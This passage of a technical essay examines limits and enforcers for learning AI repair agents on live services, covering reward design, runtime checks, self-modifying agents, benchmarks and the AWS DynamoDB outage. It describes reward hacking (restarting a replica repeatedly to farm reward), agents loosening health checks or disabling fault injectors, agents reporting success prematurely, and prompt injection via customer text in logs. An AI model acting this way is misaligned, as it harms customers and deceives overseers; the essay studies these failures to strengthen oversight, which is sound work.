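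The model earns points for each item only if it has earned those for the items before it. If replica 4 is at fault, a diagnosis that names replica 2 gets two points, however good its reasoning. One that names replica 4 and earns four points for reasoning gets seven in total. A later stage adds a point for the type of fault, which must also be correct before the reasoning counts.

This order guards against reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. He and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for both its answer and its reasoning may learn to write plausible explanations that miss the cause. They also found that rewarding the format, component and fault type all at once brought limited gains, because the model learned to give answers that were consistently but only partly correct.

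A smaller language model scores the reasoning. Its scores closely matched those of two human experts on 200 explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.88. But those explanations came from the scorer's own training data and were written by an untrained model. RL changes how OpsLLM writes, so the scorer is increasingly scoring explanations unlike the ones it learned from, and its accuracy may not survive further learning either.

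Training raised the largest model's accuracy on new faults in Online Boutique from 8.7% to 79.0%, but on an external benchmark only from 6.0% to 32.3%. The medium-sized model got 56.0% right on Online Boutique and 32% on 50 faults in Train Ticket, the ticket-booking application. A shop that had measured how often the original model misidentified the faulty replica would therefore know almost nothing about the trained model's error rate. An error rate measured on Online Boutique would be far too optimistic for another company's services.

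This reward does not depend on whether a repair restores the service or makes matters worse. ResolveAI's SRE-1 is also a diagnosis model, and two earlier RL methods that He and colleagues cite learn to locate faults. Researchers who trained systems to choose repairs have often kept the trials away from customers. Dai and colleagues used isolated copies, and Shani and Meek used old records. Microsoft's multi-armed bandits learned in production, but they compared only a few responses to hardware failures, a much narrower task than letting a language model try out its own repairs on a live service.

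One reason to start with diagnosis is that the cause of an injected fault is already known. In a real incident, engineers may take days to establish the cause, so an agent that learns from live repairs needs a reward that arrives sooner. The obvious candidate is whether the alert has cleared.

### An agent paid to clear alerts

Suppose the shop gives its agent 1 point for each alert it clears and deducts 0.01 for each minute it takes. Replica 4 again has a bad connection setting. A restart takes one minute and clears the alert 95% of the time, but the fault returns after 20 minutes. Finding the change and rolling it back takes six minutes and clears the alert 90% of the time, and when it does, the fault is gone.

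The restart earns 0.94 points on average and the rollback 0.84, so RL favours the restart. The restart also earns its reward again each time the fault comes back. At 72 alerts a day, the agent collects about 68 points a day for leaving the fault in place, compared with less than one point for fixing it.

Learning can make a service worse without breaking any limit. In a calculated example, the enforcer approves all 72 restarts in a day, and each has a 0.03% risk of leaving fewer than two replicas serving. Over the day, that risk adds up to about 2.1%. The risk per repair hasn't changed, but the policy determines how many repairs there are, and more repairs mean a higher daily risk.

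The shop could reward the agent only when an alert stays quiet for a day. A restart would then earn nothing, but the agent could still earn the reward by moving all traffic away from replica 4, which would keep the alert quiet and leave the shop with no spare capacity. The shop could add a condition about capacity, but the agent might find another shortcut. A more dependable remedy is the rule from the old hand-written loop, which pages an engineer if two restarts don't fix the fault. An enforcer can apply that rule whatever the agent's reward is. The rule ends the cycle of restarts, though it can't make the agent prefer fixing the fault to restarting.

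### Checking the learning itself

A property that engineers verified at design time may fail once the system learns in operation, as Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho (2023) point out in *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They designed runtime checkers that monitor the learning process and estimate whether an agent has enough experience to judge its policy, how close that policy is to the best one, and how long it will take to evaluate a new one.

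The example is a fictional police department that sends a patrol car to the docks, the slums or the bus station in each of six hourly shifts. The combinations of shift and location give 18 situations. The agent earns 0 to 3 points per patrol, depending on how serious a crime the patrol finds.

The checker records every step and counts how often each action led to each situation. From these counts it estimates the total reward the policy will earn from each situation, and how much limited data may have distorted that estimate. In the example, the agent has learned enough when, in all 18 situations, the estimated bias is below 5% of the estimated reward and the standard deviation is below 2%. To measure how far the policy is from the best one, the checker works out a best policy from one part of the record and evaluates it on the rest. It can then report, for example, that the current policy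 earns at least 50% of what the best one would.

The time needed to evaluate a new policy follows from a short calculation. Each update changes the estimated values by less than the one before, by a factor of at most

1 − α(1 − γ)

where α is the learning rate and γ the discount on later rewards. With α = 0.75 and γ = 0.5, the factor is 0.625. The first change can be as large as 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6 points. For changes to fall below 0.05, the number of updates n must satisfy 6 × 0.625ⁿ < 0.05, which requires n to be about 10.2. Under the patrol schedule in the example, a situation recurs every six shifts, so the prediction is 62 steps. In the simulation the agent needed only about 30, so the estimate was cautious.

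An agent gets far less experience from repairs. If a particular fault occurs in the payment service once a month, ten updates take about ten months. By then several new releases may have changed how the service responds.

The method also assumes a known, finite list of situations and actions, and the agent must try every action at least once in every situation. Until it has, the checker can only report that the property is unverified. In the payment service, the agent would have to try restarting all four replicas at once. Engineers could leave forbidden actions off the list, but they couldn't list every log an agent might read. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho leave neural networks that handle such open-ended inputs to future work. Their checkers also measure success by the agent's own reward, so an agent that has learned to earn reward by restarting replica 4 every 20 minutes could pass all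 three checks.

Gheibi, Weyns and Quin (2021), in *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning*, ask how much a learner can harm decisions that a model checker also examines. They use DeltaIoT, the sensor network on which Weyns and Iftikhar tested ActivFORMS, and their setup has 4,096 possible configurations. Simulating them all takes too long, so a simple learner predicts how many data packets each will lose. The system discards the configurations predicted to perform poorly, and a statistical model checker simulates the rest.

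Every configuration the system adopts has still gone through the model checker. A bad prediction can't get an unchecked configuration adopted, but it can make the system discard the best one. Gheibi and colleagues prove a limit on that loss:

loss ≤ √(training error + δ) + κ

The training error is the learner's average squared error on the data it learned from, and κ is the model checker's margin of error. The allowance δ covers the difference between past and future data. It shrinks as the learner gets more examples and grows with the number of inputs it uses, which was 85.

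The learner trained for 30 rounds, after which the system began discarding configurations. Over the 200 rounds of the experiment, the loss averaged 2.1 percentage points and never exceeded 10.4. This was within the bound, but the bound is very loose. If packet loss can range from 0 to 100%, and all 4,096 configurations in each of the 30 training rounds count as separate examples, the formula gives a bound of about 33 percentage points even for a learner with no training error. With the experiment's other settings and a 5% allowance for unrepresentative training data, confidence in that bound would be at most 77%. More data couldn't bring the bound below about 15 points, because part of δ comes from the model checker's margin of error.

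The proof also assumes that past and future examples come independently from the same source. That is doubtful even here, since all the configurations in one round face the same radio interference, and less plausible still for a repair agent, whose choices affect which situations it meets next. The formula also does not work for large models, because it requires more examples than the learner's capacity, a measure of how many different patterns it can fit. This learner's capacity is 86, while a neural network's grows with its number of adjustable weights. A language model's weights run into the millions, and OpsLLM's RL stage used 1,538 cases.

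Gheibi and colleagues' arrangement is more useful to an operator than their bound. The learner narrows down the options, and a separate check decides which of them the system may use. If the learner gets worse, the system may miss good repairs, or find no acceptable one and need a fallback, but it won't skip the check.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

When an agent learns by changing its instructions, people can read each change, and a separate program can test it before it becomes permanent. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*. When an agent's performance stalls or drops, their software shows it the evidence, and the agent writes a new rule for itself. The software then tests the rule by replaying up to three past failures of the same kind and up to two protected cases, in which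 the agent had done well by at least one measure.

Each replay gets scores between 0 and 1 for qualities such as task completion and correct use of tools. The software keeps the rule only if

- the score the rule was meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 in at least one failure case, and
- no score in any replayed case falls by 0.05 or more.

Suppose the payment agent was too slow to restart a crashed replica and writes the rule "If payments are failing, restart the replica at once." In a replay of that incident, the rule raises the agent's score from 0.4 to 0.9. But in a protected case, where the agent had correctly rolled back a bad setting, it now restarts the replica instead and its score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, so the software rejects the rule.

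Rules that fixed one case commonly harmed another. Tayebati and colleagues ran 16 pairs of tests, with and without their software, on app-based, command-line and customer-service tasks. Replays led to 383 rules being rejected and about 420 accepted. Of the rejected rules, 211 (55%) had improved the case that prompted them but harmed a protected one. An agent that kept every rule that fixed its latest failure would have adopted all 211, which were roughly a quarter of the rules decided by replay.

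However, two protected cases are a small sample. If a new rule spoils one past success in ten, a check of two cases chosen at random will miss the damage 81% of the time. A 95% chance of catching it would require 29 cases. The check that found the 211 conflicts may therefore have missed others.

When a replay isn't possible, the software tries the rule in the next three sessions and keeps it if the original failure becomes less frequent. This test is weaker and has no protected cases. The software used it for every rule in the command-line tasks, because a replay there would have meant rebuilding the whole environment. Rules also take effect during the trial. In a repair agent, an untested rule would therefore influence repairs to a live service, so the shop would need its enforcer most during that period.

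Rules that pass individually can still do harm together. In one set of runs, the agent at first scored 0.017 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the version without the software. By the last quarter it scored 0.016 lower, while the number of active rules had grown from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted one another, or the agent may have had too many to take into account. The software also replays stored failures under all the rules combined, but this didn't catch the decline, which was small in each task and spread over many tasks.

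Average task scores were higher with the software in all 16 pairs, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. Tayebati and colleagues didn't test an agent that adopts its own rules without any check, so the scores don't show how much the check contributed. The conflicts are stronger evidence than the scores that agents need such a check.

*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger test for an agent that diagnoses faults and stores what it learns as written knowledge and tools. A change must improve accuracy or cost on the cases that prompted it, without making the other noticeably worse. It also must not lower accuracy on a separate set of past cases, which the system reselects before each round of learning. On average across four language models, the agent found the exact cause in 59.0% of test cases, compared with 41.4% when it couldn't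 learn.

This test compares overall accuracy, so a change can pass even if it breaks one diagnosis, as long as it fixes another. That may be acceptable for diagnosis, but less so if the broken case leads to a restart of the shop's database. If a change fails, the agent can revise it up to three times using the cases it got wrong, so the revised version has learned from some of the cases that are supposed to test it.

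Another approach limits which part of an agent's instructions may change. In *VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025), a separate program reads the agent's logs and labels events with emotions, such as "frustration" for a failed task, to decide which problems matter most. It then rewrites one marked section of the agent's instructions. If the section that defines the agent's core identity changes by even one character, the program abandons the update. It can also propose changes to the agent's code, but doesn't apply them.

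Cruz tested VIGIL on an agent that sets reminders. In all 12 logged events, the agent had announced success before the reminder service confirmed it. After VIGIL's changes to the agent's instructions and code, this happened in none of 12 events, and the average delay fell from 97 seconds to 8. Even if those 12 events were independent, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. Cruz doesn't describe any test of whether the new instructions broke anything that used to work.

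Protecting part of the text guarantees that this part stays unchanged, but not that the agent follows it. The shop could put "Never restart a replica unless three others are serving" in the protected section. VIGIL might then add "When payments fail, restart immediately" to the other section. The protected sentence would be intact, but the model would read both and might follow the new one instead.

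Removing a bad lesson can be harder than undoing a bad repair. Suppose the agent notes that restarts cure connection errors, and later uses the note to write a reusable repair procedure. If an engineer deletes the note, the procedure remains. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that drew on 683 papers, found little evidence on how to repair what an agent has derived from a bad lesson, or on whether a fix lasts once the agent resumes learning. The engineer could save complete versions of the agent and return to the last good one, but the agent would lose everything useful it had learned since.

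### What 300 clean replays prove

Suppose the shop rebuilds 300 past incidents in an isolated copy of the payment service, and a new version of the agent repairs all of them without doing harm. We can then be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate is below about 1%, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would succeed on all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The range for Bindschaedler's harmless repairs came from the same kind of calculation.

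That conclusion requires independent incidents. Replaying ten incidents 30 times each also gives 300 clean results, but if each incident always turns out the same way, those results provide no more evidence than replaying each incident once, and the bound is 26%.

The guarantee also holds only for the same mix of faults. Suppose 270 of the incidents were crashes and 30 were bad settings. From 30 clean replays, the shop can conclude only that the agent's failure rate on bad settings is below about 9.5%. An agent that never fails on crashes but fails on 9.5% of bad settings has an overall failure rate of 0.95%, which fits the shop's result. If a new release makes bad settings half of all incidents, the same agent will fail on nearly 5% of all incidents.

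The result applies only to the version that the shop tested. The more changes an agent proposes, the more likely it is that a bad version will pass by luck. A version with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 4.9% chance of passing 300 replays. If the agent submits 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%, even if each faces new incidents. To keep that chance below 5%, the shop would need about 600 clean replays for each version.

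Repeating the test after every change would be slow. STRATUS averaged 812 seconds per problem on AIOpsLab, and at that rate 300 replays would take about 68 hours if run one after another. The shop could run many at once. It could also collect the agent's lessons for a month and release them together as one tested version that stays fixed until the next release.

For a small change, the shop could first compare the repairs that the old and new versions choose for each of the 300 incidents. If they differ in nine, the shop needs to rebuild only those nine incidents, provided that each version always chooses the same repair for the same incident. Language models often don't, so the shop would have to run each version several times per incident or hold the model's random choices constant. An agent that rewrites its notes after every incident leaves no time even for this shorter test, so its operator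 can rely only on limits that don't depend on the policy.

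## Can limits be checked against what the logs say?

Limits that don't depend on the agent's policy still depend on facts about the system. The shop's limit on restarts concerns how many replicas are actually serving, which the agent and the enforcer can't observe directly and must infer from telemetry. Researchers call this partial observability.

Suppose replica 4 is failing payments as before, but a bug in the log collector has swapped its label with replica 2's. The error messages now appear under replica 2, and replica 4 looks healthy. The agent requests a restart of replica 2. The enforcer reads the same labels, counts replicas 1, 3 and 4 as serving, and approves. A correctly calculated shield would approve too. In fact only replicas 1 and 3 are serving during the restart, so a single crash would leave the shop with one working replica.

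An enforcer with a correct count would have refused the action. The danger arises when the agent and the enforcer make the same mistake together. Suppose the agent picks the wrong replica in 10% of incidents and the enforcer's count is wrong in 2%. If these errors are independent, they coincide in 0.2% of incidents. If the enforcer's errors always have the same source as the agent's, they coincide in 2%, ten times as often.

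Telemetry can lead to such mistakes when data are missing, the agent misinterprets the data, or an outsider wrote part of the text.

### Dependencies that the traces miss

Storing a trace of every request is expensive, so companies often keep only a sample. Bindschaedler's kernel, which accepts only a short list of typed repair actions, uses these traces to work out which services a repair may involve. Bindschaedler found that half of the traces showed only 46% of the dependencies between services. A restart can then appear to involve only one service when several others rely on it. Bindschaedler considers underestimating a repair's scope more dangerous than overestimating it.

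The loss would probably be smaller on a busy system. Even a dependency that appears in only one trace has a 50% chance of being kept when half the traces are selected at random, so a figure as low as 46% suggests that most dependencies in those data appeared very rarely. On the small social-network application, whose dependencies were known, the method found 94% of them and reported no false ones.

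When a company keeps only a small sample of its traces, the dependencies it misses are mostly rare ones. If it keeps 1% of traces, a dependency that occurs in 1,000 requests a day will almost certainly show up. One that occurs in 20 requests has an 82% chance of being missed that day (0.99²⁰). For the shop, this might be a nightly job's use of the payment service to settle accounts with the bank. Restarting the service during that job could do unusual damage, and the day's traces would probably not show that the job depends on it.

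The kernel flags uncertain cases for a person, but its fixed rules can't fully make up for missing traces. Capping the size of a recovery group doesn't restore a missing dependency. The kernel also counts a service's callers from the same incomplete traces when it decides whether to drain the service before a restart. If those traces include 46% of the callers, a service with 30 appears to have about 14, which is below the threshold of 20 for draining. A service would need about 44 callers to reach that threshold.

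Missing data can also hide a failure. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration shop whose inventory service became unreachable. Requests to the service fell from about 1,450 a minute to none, so it reported no errors. The cart service, which depends on it, logged hundreds of refused connections and began to fail. Two published diagnosis agents wrongly identified the cart service as the cause. An enforcer that treats an absence of errors as a sign of health would have counted the inventory service as serving requests.

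This mistake is common. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, examined 154 failed diagnoses by one agent framework. The agent took silence or missing data to mean the system was healthy in 30.0% of the failures when it ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 44.2% when it ran on Qwen 3.5.

### How often agents blame the wrong component

Agents also misdiagnose faults when the evidence is available. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 90 problems on live Kubernetes systems. Each agent submits a diagnosis and then tries to repair the system. A language model grades the diagnosis using nine yes-or-no questions, and it agreed with a human expert on 95% of a sample of 100. A program checks the repair by testing whether users' requests succeed and the system is healthy.

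The researchers ran each problem with and without "noise", meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself. Each cell in the table gives the success rate without noise, then the rate with it.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
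| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis. Clark and colleagues found that agents always pursued the first plausible anomaly, which was sometimes the noise. In several cases an agent found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was investigating.

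Thirteen of the problems involve kinds of failure that older benchmarks lacked. In one, a brief shortage of processing power makes requests time out, and the services then retry so often that the system stays overloaded after the shortage ends. Without noise, Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems taken from older benchmarks, but only 28.2% of the new ones. Codex fell from 57.8% to 15.4%. Thirteen problems are too few for precise rates, but both drops are large. Agents therefore seem to be worst at diagnosing failures with a shared cause, which are also the most likely to take down several of the shop's replicas during a restart.

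Agents still fixed the system in 22% to 62% of the runs in which they had misdiagnosed the fault, compared with 68% to 89% when the diagnosis was right. Sometimes a familiar remedy for the symptom worked anyway, and sometimes the agent saw that the fault persisted and tried something else. But each further attempt changes a live system. In runs without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one, so a misdiagnosis roughly doubled the number of attempts in which a limit could fail.

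*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning apart from most other difficulties. It gave six open models ready-made alerts and an accurate map of the system, so they didn't have to search through raw telemetry. The test used 152 faults on a smaller system and 148 on a larger one. The models worked in up to three ways: answering at once, investigating step by step, or planning first. The experiment took 48,000 runs and 228 days of computing.

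The best model, a version of Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, ranked the right component and type of fault first in 31% of cases on the smaller system but only 3.5% on the larger. Guessing would have achieved 2% and 0.1%. Riddell and colleagues also listed 16 reasoning failures. Seven are general, such as inventing evidence, and five concern how an agent works, such as repeating itself without progress. The other four are specific to diagnosis, such as blaming the component that reports a symptom instead of the one that causes it. Another of these is blaming a particular replica when the evidence doesn't distinguish it from the others. In the payment service, this could lead an agent to restart a healthy replica.

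### Have newer models solved the problem?

Those six models were fairly old or small, and stronger ones do much better. Lu and colleagues had agents name the faulty service in each of 500 recorded failures. Within one framework, Qwen 3.5 was right in 79.2% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 90.0%. Bi and colleagues tested more recent models on 90 cases from eight public collections. With the coding agent Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol ranked a correct root cause first in 87.0% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 86.7%. Picking an entity at random would have been correct in 5.5% of cases.

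The choice of cases affects these results. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases and discarded any that contained several faults. They also discarded 56 cases, about one in ten, because neither a language model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault in the telemetry. That is reasonable for comparing diagnosis methods, but an operator can't discard an incident because its logs are uninformative. The task also affects the results. Sonnet 4.6 reached 90.0% when it had to name a service from recorded data, but between 51.5% and 72.6% on SREGym, where it had to describe the fault in detail while the system was running.

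Naming the right replica is harder still. On the mid-range models that Bi and colleagues tested with Codex, accuracy was 81.4% when the root cause was a whole service and 72.5% when it was a pod, which is roughly what the shop calls a replica. Suppose the shop's agent named the wrong replica 27.5% of the time, restarted a healthy replica each time it did, and the enforcer made the same mistake. If each healthy replica had a 1% chance of crashing during the minute, the risk of breaking the two-replica requirement would be about 0.57% per repair, compared with 0.03% for an agent that is always right.

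The shop could run the diagnosis several times and let the agent act only if the answers agree. This would help most with a weaker model. When run three times on GPT-6 Luna, the two agents that investigated in several steps were right only some of the time on about a third of the cases. On GPT-6.1 Sol, this happened in only 7% to 8% of cases. But both agents on Sol were wrong in all three runs on roughly a tenth of the cases, and the check could miss these errors because the three wrong answers may well agree.

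Agents also do better with instructions and tools that make them survey the available data first and check their conclusion against the evidence at the end. When Lu and colleagues added these, based on the mistakes they had found, accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of agent, model and test set, by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points. But agents misread which side of a call a signal described no less often than before, and so still confused the service that caused a problem with the one that suffered from it.

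This confusion suggests that an agent shouldn't calculate the scope of its own repairs. Lu and colleagues scored agents' accounts of how a fault had spread between services at most 0.67 out of 1, even when the agents named the right service. A fixed algorithm like the one in Bindschaedler's kernel can at least avoid adding reasoning errors to the gaps in the traces.

The agent and the checker may need different data. When Riddell and colleagues withheld metrics, the models' accuracy at locating faults usually fell by 7 to 15 percentage points. Withholding traces often improved their diagnoses, because the trace alerts were numerous and distracting. An operator might therefore show the agent fewer traces, but should give the checker as many as possible.

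### Log text that outsiders write

Logs often contain text from customers, such as a delivery note or the message attached to a payment. A language model reads that text alongside messages from the shop's own software and can't reliably separate trustworthy text from untrustworthy text. Researchers have shown that text from outsiders can mislead agents that read logs. Bindschaedler excludes this possibility from the kernel's threat model, so the low harm rates in the kernel experiments don't measure that risk.

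A good defence is to base the limit on signals that the agent neither reads nor writes. For example, the enforcer could send its own test payments to each replica and count how many succeed. A misleading sentence in a log can't change that count, because the enforcer doesn't interpret sentences.

The agent shouldn't be able to write the signal, because it could then change the reading without improving the service. An agent that may edit the health check's settings might do this by accident, "repairing" a failing replica by making the check more lenient. Similarly, Clark and colleagues point out that agents in the older benchmarks AIOpsLab and ITBench could find the program causing the fault and switch it off, so SREGym hides this program from them.

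If the agent cannot read the signal, a corrupted reading can mislead only the enforcer, and the agent's own evidence may still point to the right replica. Hiding the signal also makes it harder for reinforcement learning to find repairs that make the test payments succeed while real customers' payments fail. But the agent loses a useful source of evidence, and it can still learn something about the signal from which requests the enforcer rejects.

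Using signals separate from the logs protects the count of serving replicas, but the agent can still misread the logs and make a wrong diagnosis. If a log message leads the agent to blame a healthy database, the enforcer may find three replicas serving and approve a harmful change to the database. The shop needs other limits for that case.

### A test with deliberately wrong diagnoses

Dai and colleagues examined how their risk-limited agent handles bad diagnoses by replacing the root cause it receives with a random one in some test incidents.

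| Incidents with a random diagnosis | Faults resolved | False remediation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 0.112 |
| 10% | 77.1% | 0.128 |
| 30% | 74.8% | 0.151 |

The agent's false remediation rate rose by about a third, from 0.112 to 0.151, when 30% of the diagnoses were random. If the other 70% of incidents turned out as before, the rate among the corrupted ones must have been about 0.24 (0.112 + 0.039/0.3), so the agent avoided a bad repair in roughly three out of four of them. The runbook, which looks up a repair for each diagnosis, was more affected by corrupted diagnoses. Its overall rate rose from 0.183 to 0.206 when 10% of diagnoses were corrupted, which implies, on the same assumption, a rate of about 0.41 in those incidents.

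The limits on blast radius and irreversibility help explain the difference because they mostly concern the repair itself. Dai and colleagues calculate blast radius from the repair's target and the connections around it, without using the diagnosis. In their comparison of two repairs, restarting the database has a blast radius of 0.70 and an estimated 25% chance of a successful rollback, while clearing the cache has 0.10 and 98%. The limits can reject a database restart because it is disruptive and hard to undo, even if the agent chose it because of a wrong diagnosis. They will probably allow the agent to clear the cache when the diagnosis is wrong, but that mistake does little damage.

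The third limit, on uncertainty, also helps when the combination of the diagnosis and the other evidence is unlike anything in the training data. This may make the test too easy, because a random diagnosis will often clash with the symptoms, while real mistakes tend to be plausible. For example, Claude often mistakes a lost cache for a surge in demand. The results also don't show how many of the corrupted cases the agent passed to people.

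These limits are more reliable when a diagnosis is wrong than when data is missing. If the nightly settlement job is missing from the service map, the calculated blast radius of a restart will be too small even when the diagnosis is correct. The limits also can't be used to distinguish replica 2 from replica 4, since restarting either one affects the same neighbouring services.

### Independent health probes

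Before a restart, the shop could have the enforcer send test payments to the other three replicas, as suggested above. One payment each is too few, because a replica that fails half of its payments would pass half the time. If the rule required seven successes in a row, such a replica would pass less than 1% of the time (0.5⁷).

The rule will also block some good repairs. Suppose a healthy replica fails one test payment in 200 for unrelated reasons, such as a lost network packet. The chance that all 21 test payments succeed is then 90% (0.995²¹), so the enforcer blocks one justified restart in ten at the first attempt. It could test again, which would add a short delay. A greater weakness is that test payments may differ from real ones. If the test payments use a dummy card and never reach the bank, a replica that has lost its connection to the bank will pass.

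### Ranges instead of single readings

The enforcer could also record a range of possible values and act on the worst one. For example, it might record that two or three other replicas are serving, rather than exactly three, and refuse the restart because there may be only two.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to shields. Its shield tracks every state the system could be in, given what the shield has observed, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. If the shop knows that labels are sometimes swapped, the evidence fits two states, one with replica 2 faulty and one with replica 4 faulty. Restarting whichever of the two is healthy would be unsafe, so the shield forbids restarting either. It permits waiting, which gives the shop time to send test payments and rule out one of the states.

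The guarantee holds only if the true state is in the set. If nobody considered that the labels might be swapped, the set contains only the state in which replica 2 is faulty, and the shield allows the wrong restart.

The number of sets also grows quickly. Four replicas, each either serving or not serving, have 16 possible states, which form 65,535 non-empty sets. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) addresses this growth with smaller shields that limit how many states each set can contain.

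Carr and colleagues acknowledge that such a shield may be too cautious. In their experiments, agents that began learning with a shield stayed safe afterwards, so the researchers could eventually switch it off. A team whose agent keeps learning couldn't rely on it to stay safe without the shield.

A cautious check takes longer when there is less data. Suppose the shop counts a replica as serving only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its payments are failing. That takes 59 successful payments in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). At 25 payments a minute per replica, the enforcer has to wait about two and a half minutes, during which the faulty replica fails about 30 more payments. At night, with a tenth of the traffic, the wait is almost 24 minutes.

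When one of the shop's four replicas is faulty, the enforcer must be certain that all three others are serving before it allows the repair. With a fifth replica, the enforcer could be unsure about one and still have three that are certainly serving. The shop would pay for an extra machine instead of giving up repairs.

### Refusing to act on old readings

Even an accurate reading becomes less reliable with time. If each replica has a 1% chance of crashing in a given minute, a report that three replicas are serving has about a 0.5% chance of being out of date after ten seconds. After five minutes, the chance is 14%. The enforcer could attach an age to each reading and refuse a restart if any is more than, say, 20 seconds old.

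This rule also prevents the enforcer from treating missing reports as evidence of health. A replica that stops reporting would no longer count as serving once its last reading expired. The unreachable inventory service would also lose its healthy status if the enforcer required a recent successful request rather than just an absence of errors.

Blocking restarts when metrics are missing does the most harm during a serious outage. A network fault that stops payments may also stop the metrics, and the enforcer would then block every restart. The shop could let the agent continue with repairs that can't reduce capacity, such as restarting a replica that a recent probe found to be down, and page an engineer for the rest. The engineer may have no better data than the enforcer but can look for evidence elsewhere, for instance by logging in to the machines or asking the bank whether payments are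 arriving.

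## Do the written limits cover the harm repairs do?

Even if the shop's telemetry is accurate and its enforcer never makes a mistake, repairs can harm customers without breaking the limit on restarts. That limit is meant to keep at least two replicas serving, on the assumption that two are enough. If each replica can process 40 payments a minute, two can handle up to 80. On a busy evening with 120 payments a minute, a permitted restart followed by a crash leaves two replicas serving, and a third of the payments fail.

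The limit in this example left out a condition, the amount of traffic. Written limits can fall short in other ways. Steps that are harmless alone can do harm in sequence. For example, an agent might delete old settings files on Monday to free disk space and have no earlier settings to roll back to on Tuesday. Two repair loops can each follow their own rules and still interfere with each other. Damage can also appear after the checks have ended.

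Engineers can't review every sequence of commands in advance. Applying the seven action types of Bindschaedler's kernel to ten services gives 70 possible commands. An engineer could review those in a day, but they form 343,000 sequences of three.

### Harm without a forbidden operation

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents look after a live application for 90 minutes. About 60 faults arrive during the first hour, and around six are active at a time. Every two minutes the agent starts again with the full alert history and its own notes. A policy layer blocks forbidden operations, such as deleting the application's namespace. Tian and colleagues tested 19 combinations, consisting of a written runbook and nine other methods with two language models each.

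None of the 19 combinations attempted a forbidden operation, but in seven of them, more user requests failed or took over 2.5 seconds than in a run without repairs. The worst combination, which retrieved telemetry and wrote one repair plan per session with the model Kimi K2.5, reached 150.5% of the level without repairs.

Limiting agents to the affected services would not have prevented this result, because only 1.5% of that combination's actions fell outside those services. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna took 34.9% of its actions outside them, but its users had about as many bad requests as they would have had if it had taken no action (100.8%).

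Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since each figure averages only three runs, one per application. A method called ORBIT apparently made no changes, yet scored 92.8% with one model and 98.6% with the other. An excess of 50 percentage points is harder to explain by chance. The agents also had little time, as each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes, and no combination repaired more than 2.4% of faults while they were active. The agents' changes therefore exposed users to risk while achieving almost no successful repairs.

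### How AWS deleted the addresses of its own database

Conventional automation can do the same kind of harm on a much larger scale. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025. Programs find DynamoDB's network address by looking up its name in DNS.

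Two kinds of program keep those addresses up to date. A Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists which load balancers should receive traffic. Three Enactors, which run independently in separate data-centre zones, apply the plans to DynamoDB's endpoints, the names that customers connect to. The outage in Northern Virginia happened as follows:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, then began to update the endpoints. Unusual delays slowed it down.
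2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every endpoint.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same moment, the slow Enactor reached the main regional endpoint and replaced the new plan with its old one. It didn't repeat its check.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and the endpoint lost all its addresses.

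Deleting the active plan also stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation couldn't repair the damage. Engineers identified the cause after 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

Any of several limits would have stopped this, such as requiring the slow Enactor to repeat its check just before changing each endpoint. The check was meant to keep an old plan from replacing a newer one, so the engineers had clearly foreseen that risk. They apparently hadn't expected a delay long enough to make the check's result out of date.

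AWS could also have prohibited the clean-up from deleting a plan in use. That rule would have looked unnecessary, because the clean-up deleted only plans many generations old, which should no longer have been in use.

The easiest limit to write beforehand would have been that no operation may leave an endpoint without addresses. It resembles the shop's two-replica requirement, and its author wouldn't have had to foresee the sequence of events. But an enforcer would have had to apply it to deletions of old plans as well as to DNS changes. Because deleting old plans looks like routine housekeeping, somebody might well have written the limit and still failed to enforce it there.

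A model checker could probably have found the sequence if its model let an Enactor pause for any length of time. But an engineer could easily have left such pauses out of the model, since updates normally finished quickly.

AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide after the outage. It said it would fix the timing fault and add protection against incorrect plans before turning them on again.

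### Repair loops that removed healthy machines

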